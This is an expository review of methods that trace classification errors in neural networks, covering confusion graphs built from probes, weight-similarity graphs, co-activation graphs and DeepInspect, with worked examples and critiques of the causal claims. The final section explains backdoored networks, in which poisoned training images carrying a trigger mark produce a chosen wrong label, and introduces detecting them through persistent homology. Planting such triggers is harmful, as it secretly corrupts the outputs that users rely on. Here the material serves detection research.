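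They describe choosing the settings automatically as an open problem. A statistical method does this for ordinary Mapper graphs, but it is not clear how to extend it to theirs.

The settings matter less for some conclusions than for others. Radiologists' verdicts on flagged X-rays and a correction layer's accuracy on truly new digits are valid tests whatever the stopping size, and poor settings would only make the method perform worse on them. Claims about the graph itself, such as the number of failure groups or where two classes separate, have no outside answer to be compared with. The same feature should at least appear across a wide range of settings, and the studies here mostly do not show that it does.

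## Following class confusion from layer to layer

With Mapper, the analyst decides which inputs belong together, but a labelled dataset already divides them into classes. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein et al., 2026) builds graphs with one node per class and arrows for the mistakes between classes. Its method, GRAPHIC, produces such a graph for several layers of a network and at many points in training. The graphs might therefore show in which layers cats and dogs are still mixed up and in which they are separated. Rathore and colleagues looked for something similar in branching points, but GRAPHIC starts from counts of wrong answers.

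### From a hidden layer to a graph

A network gives an answer only at its last layer, so nobody can directly count the confusions at layer 5. Fröhlich and colleagues instead train a small extra classifier on each layer's activations. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed such classifiers, now usually known as probes, in 2016. For layer $k$ with activations $h^{(k)}$, the probe computes

$$z^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W^{(k)}_{\mathrm{lin}}h^{(k)} + b^{(k)}_{\mathrm{lin}}\right)$$

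Here $W^{(k)}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and $b^{(k)}_{\mathrm{lin}}$ are the probe's weights and bias, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. The network's own weights stay fixed. Because the probe only adds up weighted activations, it can separate two classes perfectly only if a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions) can divide them.

The probe can be trained on either the true labels or the network's predictions. With the true labels, its accuracy measures how well a linear rule can separate the classes at that layer. Training on the predictions makes the probe imitate the network, including its mistakes, and Fröhlich and colleagues prefer this for studying what the network has learned. They train each probe on 80% of the training images and count confusions on the other 20% and on a separate validation set.

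The counts go into a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Suppose a probe at layer 5 gives these invented results:

| True class | Answer "cat" | Answer "dog" | Answer "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The graph omits the diagonal, which holds the correct answers, and has an arrow for every other number above zero. The arrow from cat to dog has weight 0.35 and the arrow back has weight 0.10. An undirected graph would average the two to 0.225 and hide that the network mistakes cats for dogs 3.5 times as often as it mistakes dogs for cats.

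The arrows leaving "cat" add up to 0.40, the share of cats that the probe misclassifies. This sum is the node's out-degree. The arrows arriving at "dog" add up to 0.45, its in-degree. A class with a high in-degree is called a hub, and the probe predicts it too often.

Fröhlich and colleagues find communities of classes with a version of modularity for directed graphs, which calculates the expected weight of an arrow from the out-degree of the class it leaves and the in-degree of the class it enters. Three classes are too few for this method, because separating the trucks from the animals scores about −0.05, which is worse than leaving all three in one group.

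They also measure assortativity, which shows whether confusions stay inside groups that a person has chosen beforehand, such as animals and vehicles:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(E) - \mathbf{1}^{T}EE\,\mathbf{1}}{1 - \mathbf{1}^{T}EE\,\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry $E_{uv}$ is the average weight of the arrows from classes in group $u$ to classes in group $v$, rescaled so that all entries sum to 1. $\mathrm{Tr}(E)$ is the share inside groups, and $\mathbf{1}^{T}EE\,\mathbf{1}$ is the share expected there if the groups made no difference. So $r$ is 1 when every confusion stays inside a group and about 0 when the groups are irrelevant. The journal version by Fröhlich and colleagues uses the sum of the squared entries of $E$ instead of $\mathbf{1}^{T}EE\,\mathbf{1}$, but then $r$ would be 1/3 for two groups with evenly spread confusions. The formula above comes from a version dated a month later, and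 it fits their finding that random groups score close to 0.

### How the confusions changed during training

The main experiments use CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Fröhlich and colleagues trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, for 71 epochs, or passes through the training data. They also trained a small vision transformer, which they call EffVit, for 1,000 epochs, and again for 341 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They placed probes at four points in ResNet-50 and five in EffVit. Each ResNet-50 "layer" in their analysis is a block of at least nine convolutional layers, so even a perfect result would locate an error only roughly.

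After one epoch, ResNet-50 classified 3.14% of images correctly, and its wrong answers were concentrated in "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". Fröhlich and colleagues then repeated the first epoch with the same starting weights but the training images in a different order. "Road" replaced "sea" and "bear" replaced "possum", while "computer keyboard" remained a common wrong answer. The order of the data therefore affects which classes the network wrongly predicts most often early in training, though a single reordering can't show how large the effect usually is.

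By epoch 26, with accuracy at 54.95%, people, trees and animals had formed recognisable communities. At epoch 71, with accuracy at 70.26%, there were more communities and fewer confusions between them. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) describes a similar pattern in both convolutional networks and transformers, in which the similarities between classes increase sharply early on, then become more refined and finally stabilise.

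The communities did not match the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which spread mammals over several categories. Assortativity was low for the superclasses but moderate to high for a division into natural and man-made things. Random divisions with the same group sizes scored close to zero, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

High modularity was less informative. Towards the end of training, EffVit made almost no mistakes on its training images. The few remaining confusions gave a high modularity, but Fröhlich and colleagues consider the resulting groupings meaningless.

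In both networks, "otter" and "girl" were among the five classes with the most errors, and "motorcycle", "road" and "sunflower" were among the five easiest. Both networks learned from the same images, so a class's difficulty could come from the subject itself or from how the dataset's images show it.

### Fish, maples and children

Fröhlich and colleagues traced several strong arrows to problems in the data. In layer 2 of the trained ResNet-50, the probe often labelled flatfish as men but did not label men as flatfish. This happened because many of the flatfish images show an angler holding up his catch. Other researchers had already noticed this flaw, so it is a good test of whether the graph can reveal such flaws. A 2017 method, which used only the final layer and discarded weak confusions, had missed the connection.

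The trained network also often mistook maples for oaks, and somewhat less often oaks for maples. Most of the maples were photographed in autumn colours and most of the oaks in green. Fröhlich and colleagues tested this explanation by recolouring five images of each tree by hand:

- They turned three autumn maples green. Two became "oak" and one became "willow".
- Of the two green maples given a colour change, one went from "oak" to the correct answer. The other was already correct, and its maple probability rose from 14.62% to 15.67%.
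- Two of the five recoloured oaks became "maple". The other three stayed "oak", with a higher probability for "maple".

Six of the ten answers changed, five of them between maple and oak in the expected direction. This is stronger evidence than is available for most error groups, because the test changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on the answer. But ten images is a very small sample, and the test did not include other edits of similar size, such as recolouring the sky, for comparison. The test also concerns a property of the photographs, so it does not show which layer or units respond to leaf colour.

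The labels were the suspected cause of confusion among the classes "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "baby". Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label the validation images of these classes, with some images appearing twice. People made fewer mistakes than the network but also confused boys, girls and babies with one another. They gave a repeated image the same label only 83% of the time, and 71% of them labeled one picture of a boy differently the second time. Carelessness probably explains little of this inconsistency, since participants found at most two slips per 100 images in their own answers.

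So some of the recorded errors would be hard for anyone to avoid. But the network confused women with girls in both directions, while people seldom called a woman a girl. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the many pictures of women in bikinis may have taught the network to expect a bikini on a woman, but they did not test this.

On Tiny ImageNet, the graph pointed to convertibles labelled as sports cars and to tabby cats confused with Egyptian cats. Tabby is a coat pattern that many Egyptian cats have. The researchers inspected these images but ran no further test.

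### Does a confused probe show where the error arises?

The probe at layer 5 misclassifies 35% of cats as dogs. This shows that the error arises at layer 5 only if the probe fails because the information is missing and later layers depend on the same information as the probe. Either assumption can be false, even if a probe at layer 4 did better.

A layer can hold information that no linear rule can extract. For example, a layer might have two units, $a$ and $b$, whose activations are (0, 0) or (1, 1) for cats and (0, 1) or (1, 0) for dogs. No straight line separates the two classes, so if the four cases are equally common, a linear probe gets at most 75% right. Yet the next layer needs only one unit that computes $c = \max(0, a + b - 1)$, because $a + b - 2c$ is 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog. The probe's failure would wrongly suggest that the first layer had lost the distinction, even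 though the network uses it in the next layer.

This happened with the flatfish, which belonged to the human community at layer 2 but not at layer 4. The later blocks work only from layer 2's output, so that output must already have contained the information they used to separate fish from men. Most of the confusion at layer 2 therefore did not become errors in the network's final output.

During training, probes on EffVit's early layers became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while those on its later layers kept improving. Fröhlich and colleagues found the same pattern in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers and on Tiny ImageNet. The network as a whole was learning to classify better, but someone who relied on the probes alone might conclude that the early layers were performing worse.

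The opposite problem occurs when a probe can read a distinction that the network doesn't use. Suppose one unit in layer 5 is active on every cat and no dog, but its outgoing weights are zero. The probe can give that unit a large weight and separate the classes perfectly, while the network still misclassifies cats as dogs. An analyst would then conclude that layer 5 is fine and look for the fault in later layers, even if the features that the network does use had gone wrong in layer 3. Early in training, probes that learned from the true labels were more accurate than ResNet-50 itself, so the activations already supported better predictions than the network's last layer produced.

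Training the probe on the network's predictions helps only partly, because the probe can still fail to reproduce them. If the layer-5 probe labels 35% of cats as "dog" and the finished network labels only 12% that way, at least 23 percentage points are mistakes of the probe alone. Fröhlich and colleagues found that different starting values, learning rates and batch sizes hardly changed the probes' results. The measurements are therefore repeatable, but a stable probe can still rely on information that the network doesn't use.

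GRAPHIC's claims about layers thus reach level 1, association. Fröhlich and colleagues came close to level 2 by testing the probes on images not used to train them. But they report the probes' accuracy and confusions for whole classes, and two classifiers can have the same accuracy while failing on different photographs. To reach level 2, they would have to show that a probe's wrong answer on a new photograph predicts the network's wrong answer on that photograph. To reach level 3, someone would have to change the direction in the activations that the probe uses and check whether the network's answer changes too.

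### A similarity graph from the last layer's weights

Probes take hours to train, but in *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) build a graph of classes without running any images through the network. They treat the last layer's list of weights for each class as the network's template for that class, and join classes whose templates have high cosine similarity.

There is a good reason to expect similar templates to go with confusions. If $h$ is the list of activations entering the last layer, the scores for cat and dog differ by

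$$s_{\mathrm{cat}} - s_{\mathrm{dog}} = (w_{\mathrm{cat}} - w_{\mathrm{dog}})\cdot h + (b_{\mathrm{cat}} - b_{\mathrm{dog}})$$

When the two lists of weights are nearly the same, the first term is small for most photographs, so a small change in the activations can more easily reverse the answer.

Filus and colleagues divide the classes into groups with a clustering algorithm and keep only the strongest connections that join each group without forming loops. They build a second graph in the same way from the network's actual confusions. Similarity Graph Compliance is the share of one graph's edges that also appear in the other:

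$$\mathrm{SGC}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_s \cap \mathcal{E}_t|}{|\mathcal{E}_s|}$$

When the weight graph is the source $s$ and the confusion graph is the target $t$, compliance is the share of similar class pairs that the network confuses. Swapping the graphs gives the share of confusions that similarity can account for. In the invented example, the strongest confusions join cat to dog and dog to truck. If the weights join cat to dog and cat to truck, one of the two edges matches and the compliance is 0.5. A looser version counts an edge as matched if any path in the target graph connects the two classes. It gives 1 in the example because every class is connected to every other.

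Their other measure, Similarity Depth, uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. For each pair of joined classes, they find the most specific category that contains both and record its depth. For a golden retriever and a garbage truck, that category is "whole", at depth 4. For eight networks trained on the 100 classes of Mini-ImageNet, the average depth over all edges was between 6.66 and 7.70, compared with roughly 8.4 to 9.1 for graphs built from WordNet itself, so the networks mostly joined fairly closely related classes.

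The main result is that networks with greater depth had higher compliance. Filus and colleagues describe the relationship as proportional, and clearest for the share of similar pairs that the network confuses. They show the compliance values only in plots, without a correlation coefficient or a comparison with chance. For the strict measure, the chance level is about 2%, which is the share of edges that two random loop-free graphs have in common when each connects all 100 classes. The looser measure needs a baseline much more, because it is automatically 100% when the target graph has only one group. One of the four clustering algorithms put all the classes in a single group for seven of the eight networks.

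The depth values also vary with the algorithm. DenseNet121 scored 7.36 with the Louvain method and 6.66 with another, a difference of 0.70. Under Louvain, all eight networks fell within 0.38 of each other, between 7.32 and 7.70. A trend across eight networks could easily depend on such choices, or on something else that varies between the networks, such as overall accuracy.

Some individual edges resemble the flatfish case. One network's weights joined "coral reef" to "rock beauty", a reef fish, probably because the two often appear in the same photographs. Another joined "robin" to "stage", which Filus and colleagues tentatively attribute to similar backgrounds and to instruments that look like branches. They based these explanations on a few selected images and did not test them by editing the images.

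They label one of their two comparisons "similarities causing confusions", but an overlap between two graphs shows only an association. In principle, the weights could be used to forecast which classes the network will confuse, because they are available before errors on new images are counted. That would be level 2 evidence about pairs of classes if the agreement clearly exceeded chance. It would not show where an error originates, since similar templates in the last layer may reflect features that earlier layers had already failed to separate.

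## Neurons shared by confused classes

A graph of classes can show that a network mistakes cats for dogs, but not which neurons might be responsible. In *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, Horta and Mileo (2019) proposed putting neurons and classes into the same graph. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) tried this co-activation graph on a larger network and claimed that classes with many neurons in common account for most of the mistakes. If so, the neurons that two confused classes share are possible causes of the confusion.

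### Building the graph

Horta and colleagues run test images through a trained network and record one number per neuron for each image. For a convolutional filter, they use the average of its activation map, which discards where in the image the filter responded. They then compute the Spearman correlation between every pair of neurons, including pairs in different layers. The output units, one per class, are also nodes in the graph, so an edge between a neuron and the "cat" output means that the neuron tends to be more active on images with a higher cat score.

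Almost any two neurons have some correlation, so *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis* (Horta, 2023) keeps only edges with a weight above 0.3. Horta chose this value because many graph algorithms cannot handle negative weights and because a higher threshold would have cut some output classes off from the rest of the graph.

A drawback of the threshold is that it removes every negative correlation, which Hod and colleagues kept by squaring. Carlsson and colleagues saw some neurons go quiet when a noisy 5 became an 8. With the threshold, those neurons would probably have no edge to the output for 8, although their silence was the clearest sign of the mistake.

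The largest example in the 2021 paper is MobileNetV2, a convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with 94.43% accuracy. Its graph has 4,012 nodes and 184,144 edges, about 2.3% of all possible pairs. The Louvain method divides it into three communities with a modularity of 0.489, and ten runs gave the same division. The ten classes fall into them as follows:

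- deer, dog and horse
- frog, bird and cat
- airplane, ship, truck and automobile

A setting that favours larger communities merges the two animal groups. Horta repeated the analysis on a MobileNetV2 with random weights and got a modularity of 0.22, with animals and vehicles mixed in all three communities. The division into animals and vehicles therefore comes from training.

It is less clear that the communities match the network's mistakes. Horta and colleagues expect mistakes to be more common within a community than between communities. However, *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) found that three other networks trained on CIFAR-10 all tended to confuse cats with dogs, birds with deer, and automobiles with trucks. The MobileNetV2 communities separate cats from dogs and birds from deer. MobileNetV2 may make different mistakes,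 but Horta and colleagues do not report which classes it confuses.

The Louvain method also assigns each node to exactly one community, so it cannot represent a neuron that belongs with both cats and dogs. Counting shared neurons requires looking at the edges.

### The numbers behind "most of the mistakes"

The 2021 paper gives no figure for its claim about shared neurons. Horta's thesis does give some, for two small networks trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. For each pair of classes, Horta computes the Jaccard similarity,

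$$J(a,b) = \frac{|N(a) \cap N(b)|}{|N(a) \cup N(b)|}$$

where $N(a)$ is the set of nodes with an edge to class $a$. If "cat" has edges to 40 neurons and "dog" to 50, and 30 of these are the same, then $J = 30/60 = 0.5$. Horta then compares this number with how often the network mistakes either class for the other.

For larger datasets, Horta replaces the count of shared neurons with a node embedding, a list of numbers for each node, calculated so that nodes with similar surroundings in the graph get similar lists. In the thesis, Horta tries two ways of calculating the embedding on three networks per dataset.

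| Dataset | Measure of class similarity | Spearman correlation with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Shared neurons | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shared neurons | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Node embeddings | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| ImageNet | Node embeddings | 0.12 to 0.16 |

All the correlations are positive, so classes that are close in the graph tend to be confused more often. But these correlations compare rankings and don't measure the share of mistakes that overlapping classes cause. To support the claim that they cause *most* mistakes, one would have to add up the mistakes for the pairs with the greatest overlap. Horta does not report that sum, and gives no correlation for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

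The two highest figures are also based on little data. Ten classes make only 45 pairs, and the pairs aren't independent because each class appears in nine of them. Horta reports an accuracy of over 97% for both networks. If that was measured on the 10,000 test images, each network made fewer than 300 mistakes, or fewer than seven per pair on average.

The ImageNet figures are low partly because a thousand classes make 499,500 pairs, and most of those pairs probably have no mistakes to rank. The same embeddings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the distances between classes in WordNet, so on ImageNet the graph was much better at recovering which classes are similar in meaning than which ones the network confuses.

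### How much of the correlation is built in

Because the outputs are nodes, part of the link between shared neurons and mistakes follows from the way Horta and colleagues construct the graph. Suppose the cat and dog outputs rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, and a neuron has a correlation of 0.9 with the cat output. Its correlation with the dog output then has a lower limit:

$$r_{nd} \geq r_{nc}\,r_{cd} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{nc}^2)(1 - r_{cd}^2)}$$

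Here $n$ is the neuron, $c$ the cat output and $d$ the dog output. The right-hand side is about $0.72 - 0.26 = 0.46$, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the neuron must have an edge to both classes, whatever it does in the network. Two classes with strongly correlated outputs will therefore share neurons almost automatically, and one would expect correlated outputs for two classes that a network distinguishes poorly.

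The result isn't entirely circular, because correlated outputs need not lead to mistakes. Suppose a network gives every cat a cat score of 9 and a dog score of 8, gives every dog the reverse, and gives all other images 0 for both. Its cat and dog outputs are strongly correlated, but it never confuses the two. The correlations of 0.50 and 0.66 are therefore real findings about these two networks, but they don't show that the hidden neurons matter. A simple test would be to predict the mistakes from the correlation between the two outputs alone. If that worked as well as counting shared neurons, the hidden neurons would add nothing to the prediction.

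There is better evidence that a neuron with a strong edge to a class affects that class's score. For each class, Horta artificially activated the neurons in the first fully connected layer that were most correlated with it. With the top seven active, the clothing network gave the expected answer for all ten classes. The digit network gave the expected answer 80% of the time. These neurons were at least one layer away from the output, so the result did not follow directly from the output weights.

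Unlike the comparison of shared neurons with mistakes, this test is an intervention. But it concerns how the network reaches any answer, right or wrong, and Horta does not report activating seven randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The test also did not include neurons shared by two classes, so we don't know whether activating the neurons that "shirt" shares with "coat" would produce one answer, the other, or an unpredictable mixture.

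### Removing the most central neurons

Horta and colleagues also removed neurons from all three networks, choosing them by their centrality, or importance within the graph. They used two measures, degree and PageRank. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, takes into account not only a node's own edges but also how important its neighbours are:

$$PR(i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{j} \frac{A_{ij}}{D(j)}\,PR(j)$$

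The sum runs over the neighbours $j$ of node $i$. $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between them, $D(j)$ is the degree of $j$, and $N$ is the number of nodes. The damping factor $d$ is usually 0.85 (Gross and Spieker, 2025, *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*). A random walker on the graph usually follows an edge, favouring heavier ones, and otherwise jumps to a random node. A node's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there.

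The experiment removes neurons one at a time, from highest centrality to lowest, by setting each neuron's weights and bias to zero, and measures the network's accuracy after each removal. A second run starts from the lowest centrality instead. With PageRank as the centrality measure, all three networks lost accuracy quickly when the highest-ranked neurons were removed first, and stayed accurate for longer when the lowest-ranked ones were.

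The results for degree were inconsistent across datasets. Removing high-degree neurons did a lot of damage on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, removing low-degree neurons did more damage, and on the digits the order of removal made little difference.

Horta and colleagues say that these results don't contradict each other because a neuron with a low degree can have a high PageRank. That is possible, but in an undirected graph the two measures are usually very similar. For example, if a graph consists of one node joined to three others by edges of weight 0.5, the central node has 50% of the total degree and, with $d = 0.85$, 48% of the total PageRank. Without the random jumps, the two shares would be equal in any connected undirected graph. It is therefore surprising that the two rankings gave opposite results on Fashion-MNIST. Horta and colleagues leave the role of the central neurons as an open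 question, and it would be unwise to read much into PageRank in particular until someone explains the difference.

The experiments also don't include a run that removes neurons in random order, or one that takes the high- and low-ranked neurons from the same layers. If high-PageRank neurons are mostly in narrow layers, where each neuron carries more of the information, removing them would hurt the network's performance for that reason alone.

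### Why lost accuracy does not explain a confusion

Even with better controls, a fall in overall accuracy would show only that the network relies on these neurons to classify correctly, not that they cause a particular confusion. To explain why the network mistakes cats for dogs, one needs to find neurons whose removal makes that mistake *less* common.

A neuron that supports two classes equally may have no influence on the choice between them. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer adds 10 points to the cat score and 10 to the dog score, and nothing to any other. In this invented example, the network misreads one cat and gets another right:

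| Photograph | Shared neuron | Cat score | Dog score | Frog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread cat | Active | 11 | 12 | 4 | Dog |
| Misread cat | Removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | Frog |
| Correctly read cat | Active | 12 | 11 | 4 | Cat |
| Correctly read cat | Removed | 2 | 1 | 4 | Frog |

Removing the neuron lowers accuracy, as in the PageRank experiment. It also eliminates the confusion between cats and dogs, since the network now classifies both as frogs. But the gap between the cat and dog scores is one point in every row, so the network is no better at telling the two apart. The neuron probably responds to something cats and dogs share, such as fur. The mistake comes from neurons that affect the two scores differently, and the two classes may not share those neurons.

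This is a serious problem for Horta and colleagues' suggestion to retrain the shared neurons. It is less clear-cut in earlier layers, where a neuron can affect the two scores differently through later layers even if it correlates equally with both. Shared neurons there could contribute to a confusion, but this would need testing.

A suitable test would use one set of images to find the neurons shared by "cat" and "dog", then silence those neurons on another set. It would count cats called dogs, dogs called cats, other mistakes, and correct answers. It would then repeat this with the same number of neurons from the same layers, with similar activity but an edge to only one of the two classes. The claim would gain support if silencing the shared neurons corrected more of the cats called dogs than silencing the others did, without spoiling correct answers on other images. To test the proposed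 repair, one could retrain only the shared neurons in one copy of the network and only an equal number of other neurons in another, then compare the two copies' mistakes on new images.

Horta and colleagues nearly propose something similar. They expect that removing central neurons from the community that contains footwear would harm recognition of "sandal" more than "coat", but they leave testing this for future work.

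### Transformers and graph neural networks

Later studies have built co-activation graphs for other kinds of network. In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) used the hidden units of transformer encoders as nodes, and tested a transformer of their own and BERT, a widely used language model, on a classification task. They found clusters of classes with related meanings and, as in the image networks, a positive correlation between class similarity and the frequency of mistakes. The pattern is therefore less likely to be limited to convolutional networks, but the evidence is still correlational.

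Raj and Mileo, in *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers Embedding with Functional Semantic Activation Mapping*, applied the idea to graph neural networks. These classify the nodes of a graph, such as products joined by an edge when customers often buy them together, and each layer combines a node's information with that of its neighbours. Too many layers can make all the nodes look alike, a problem called oversmoothing. Raj and Mileo built a separate co-activation graph for each layer and compared networks of one to four layers:

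| Dataset | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, four layers | Correlation, one layer | Correlation, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photos | 95% | 93% | 0.681 | 0.780 |
| Coauthor CS | 98% | 95% | 0.589 | 0.834 |
| Amazon Computers | 89% | 86% | 0.683 | 0.917 |

These correlations are much higher than Horta's, but it is unclear what they measure. A note to the results describes them as correlations between the network's accuracy and measures taken from the graph, while the discussion treats them as correlations between the overlap of two classes and the mistakes between them, which is what the earlier work measured. Some accuracies also differ between the table and the text. For the four-layer network on Amazon Computers, the table gives 86% and the text 89%.

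Raj and Mileo interpret the higher correlations as a sign that classes overlap more in deeper networks, but that doesn't follow on either reading of the correlation. If the correlation is between overlap and mistakes, it can rise because mistakes become more concentrated in the classes that already overlapped, while the overlap stays the same. Oversmoothing remains a plausible explanation for the lower accuracy, and it could increase both overlap and mistakes without any particular neuron causing them.

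Most of these graphs also have a more basic weakness for studying errors. They compute one set of correlations from all the images, and a network with 94.43% accuracy misclassifies only about one image in eighteen, so the edges mostly describe the network when it is right.

Gross and Spieker's use of the graph suggests a remedy. They study reinforcement learning policies, which are networks that learn by trial and error which action to take. They analyse the activations separately for different kinds of situation, such as critical situations, where the choice of action matters a great deal, and uncritical ones. The same approach would work for classification errors, though they did not study those. One could build one graph from correctly classified cats and another from cats misclassified as dogs, then look for edges that appear only in the second.

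### Pairs of neurons that are rarely active together

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, looked at individual inputs and at the pairs of neurons that a co-activation graph leaves out. They reasoned that if two neurons are almost never active together on the training images, their joint activity on a new image might be a warning. They define the co-activation rate of neuron $n$ with neuron $m$ as

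$$\mathrm{rate}(n,m) = \frac{\text{images on which both are active}}{\text{images on which } n \text{ is active}}$$

If $n$ is active on 1,000 training images and $m$ is active on 20 of those, the rate is 2%. Myllyaho and colleagues call a co-activation rare if its rate is below a chosen limit, and they tried limits of 5%, 1% and 0.1%.

They trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, each time leaving out one kind of clothing, and then counted the rare co-activations on test images of all ten kinds. For a convolutional network that had never seen an ankle boot, the counts at the 5% limit were:

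| Test images | Number | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 8,265 | 39,026 | 9,380 | 739,477 |
| Misclassified | 735 | 40,490 | 13,811 | 688,498 |
| Ankle boots | 1,000 | 115,803 | 85,318 | 494,998 |

The mean number of rare co-activations is only about 4% higher for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The difference is statistically significant, as the medians suggest, but too small to be a good way of detecting mistakes. Suppose we flagged every image with more than 13,811 rare co-activations, a threshold that half of the misclassified images exceed. If 40% of the correctly classified images also exceeded it, there would be about nine false alarms for every mistake found. Myllyaho and colleagues also describe this use as less promising.

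The method does much better on ankle boots, which are in effect a systematic error that the researchers planted. The network was trained without any examples of that label, so it was bound to misclassify boots as a group. The unusual activity they caused showed up on test images that were not used to compute the rates. Myllyaho and colleagues suggest monitoring the average count over time, so that a rise would warn operators that the inputs have changed.

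However, a total count doesn't show which neurons are involved. The next step would be to find the pairs that become active on ankle boots and rarely on anything else, and Myllyaho and colleagues suggest looking for the most informative pairs. Even then, unusual activity might only be a sign that the input is unfamiliar, not the cause of the particular wrong answer.

### Finding confused classes without a graph

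DeepInspect, the tool that Tian and colleagues used to find the confusions on CIFAR-10, needs no graph. For every neuron and every class, it calculates how often the neuron's output exceeds 0.5 on images that the network assigns to that class. Each class then has a list of frequencies, one per neuron, and DeepInspect measures the distance between two lists:

$$\Delta(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \left(P(n_i \mid a) - P(n_i \mid b)\right)^2}$$

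Suppose a network has three neurons, with frequencies of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 for cats, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 for dogs, and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 for trucks. The distance is 0.14 between cats and dogs and 1.17 between cats and trucks. DeepInspect would therefore report cats and dogs as the pair at risk of confusion.

The network should confuse classes more often when the distance between them is short, so the expected correlation is negative. Tian and colleagues found −0.55 for a network trained on COCO, a set of photographs that each show several objects, and −0.86 for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They also checked how many of the closest 1% of class pairs were among those the network confused unusually often. For comparison, they ranked the pairs by the similarity of their last-layer weights, the same information that Filus and colleagues later used for their graph of classes.

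| Dataset | DeepInspect | Last-layer weights | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 31 of 31 | 26 of 31 | 1 of 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39 of 49 | 22 of 49 | 2 of 49 |
| ImageNet | 1,073 of 4,995 | 1,591 of 4,995 | 65 of 4,995 |

DeepInspect did better on the first two datasets, but on ImageNet the weights gave the better ranking, and using them doesn't require running images through the network. When Tian and colleagues reported more than the top 1% of pairs, they found more of the real confusions but also reported many false ones. With a looser limit on CIFAR-100, they found 72% of the confused pairs, but only 26% of the pairs they reported were actually confused.

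The method can also find errors that depend on what else is in the picture. One of the networks often misclassified a man with a baby as a woman, and its activation frequencies for "baby" were much closer to those for "woman" than to those for "man". Tian and colleagues turn this into a score by dividing the difference between the two distances by their sum. For example, if the distance is 2 from "baby" to "woman" and 6 from "baby" to "man", the score is $4/8 = 0.5$. On average across their experiments, about two thirds of the biased pairs DeepInspect reported were real.

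DeepInspect is less prone to the circularity found in the co-activation graph. It lists the same 26,560 neurons for a network with 80 classes and for one with 1,000, so the output units are evidently not among them. But it groups images by the class the network predicts, so a cat misclassified as a dog counts as a dog. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of cats and 10% of dogs, and one in ten of the images that the network calls "dog" is a cat. If the neuron behaves the same way on those cats as on other cats, it will be active on 17% of the images called "dog" instead of 10%. Misclassifications alone therefore bring the two classes slightly closer together. Using predicted classes does, however, let a user run the tool on unlabelled images.

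The graph seems to add little for someone who only wants to know which classes a network confuses. Counting the neurons that two classes share uses only the edges that end at an output. The MobileNetV2 graph has at most 40,065 of these, so at least 78% of its edges are unused. The edges that are used amount to a table of classes and neurons, much like DeepInspect's.

The other edges, between hidden neurons, do affect the communities, PageRank and node embeddings. They might show that the neurons shared by cats and dogs belong to a larger group that is usually active together, which would help a researcher choose what to silence. To test whether these edges also help predict mistakes, one could rank a single network's class pairs separately by node embeddings, activation frequencies, last-layer weights and output correlations, then compare each ranking with the network's mistakes on new images.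 Horta compared the graphs of trained and untrained networks, but did not compare the graph with these simpler methods.

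## Planted errors: networks with a hidden trigger

Most of the confusions described so far arose by accident, so researchers could only infer what in the training data had caused them. The cause of a planted error is known because someone deliberately adds training images that carry a distinctive mark and a chosen wrong label. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but gives that label to any image with the mark. Researchers call the mark a trigger and the hidden behaviour a trojan or a backdoor.

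A network with a hidden trigger is an unusually clean test for methods that trace errors. Its wrong answers are systematic by construction, since all the affected inputs share the trigger. A researcher can show the network the same photograph with and without the trigger, and can train networks of the same design without the planted error for comparison.

Even when someone plants a trigger, nobody knows which internal parts of the network produce the error, because that person chooses only the data and the training procedure sets the weights. There is no list of responsible neurons to check a method's results against, so researchers still have to intervene on the neurons it identifies to test whether they are responsible.

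### Persistent homology on four neurons

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for signs of a trojan in the correlations between neurons. They start from a co-activation graph, but they keep every pair of neurons and turn each correlation $\rho_{ij}$ into a distance:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \rho_{ij}$$

Two neurons that rise and fall together are at distance 0, and two uncorrelated neurons are at distance 1.

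Horta had to pick a threshold for keeping edges. Persistent homology avoids that choice by raising the threshold gradually and recording which shapes appear and how long they last. Suppose there are four neurons, A to D, one in each of four successive layers. The correlations are 0.7 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, 0.7 for C and D, 0.5 for A and D, and 0.3 for the other two pairs. At each threshold, the graph contains all edges of that length or shorter. A triangle counts as filled once its three edges are present.

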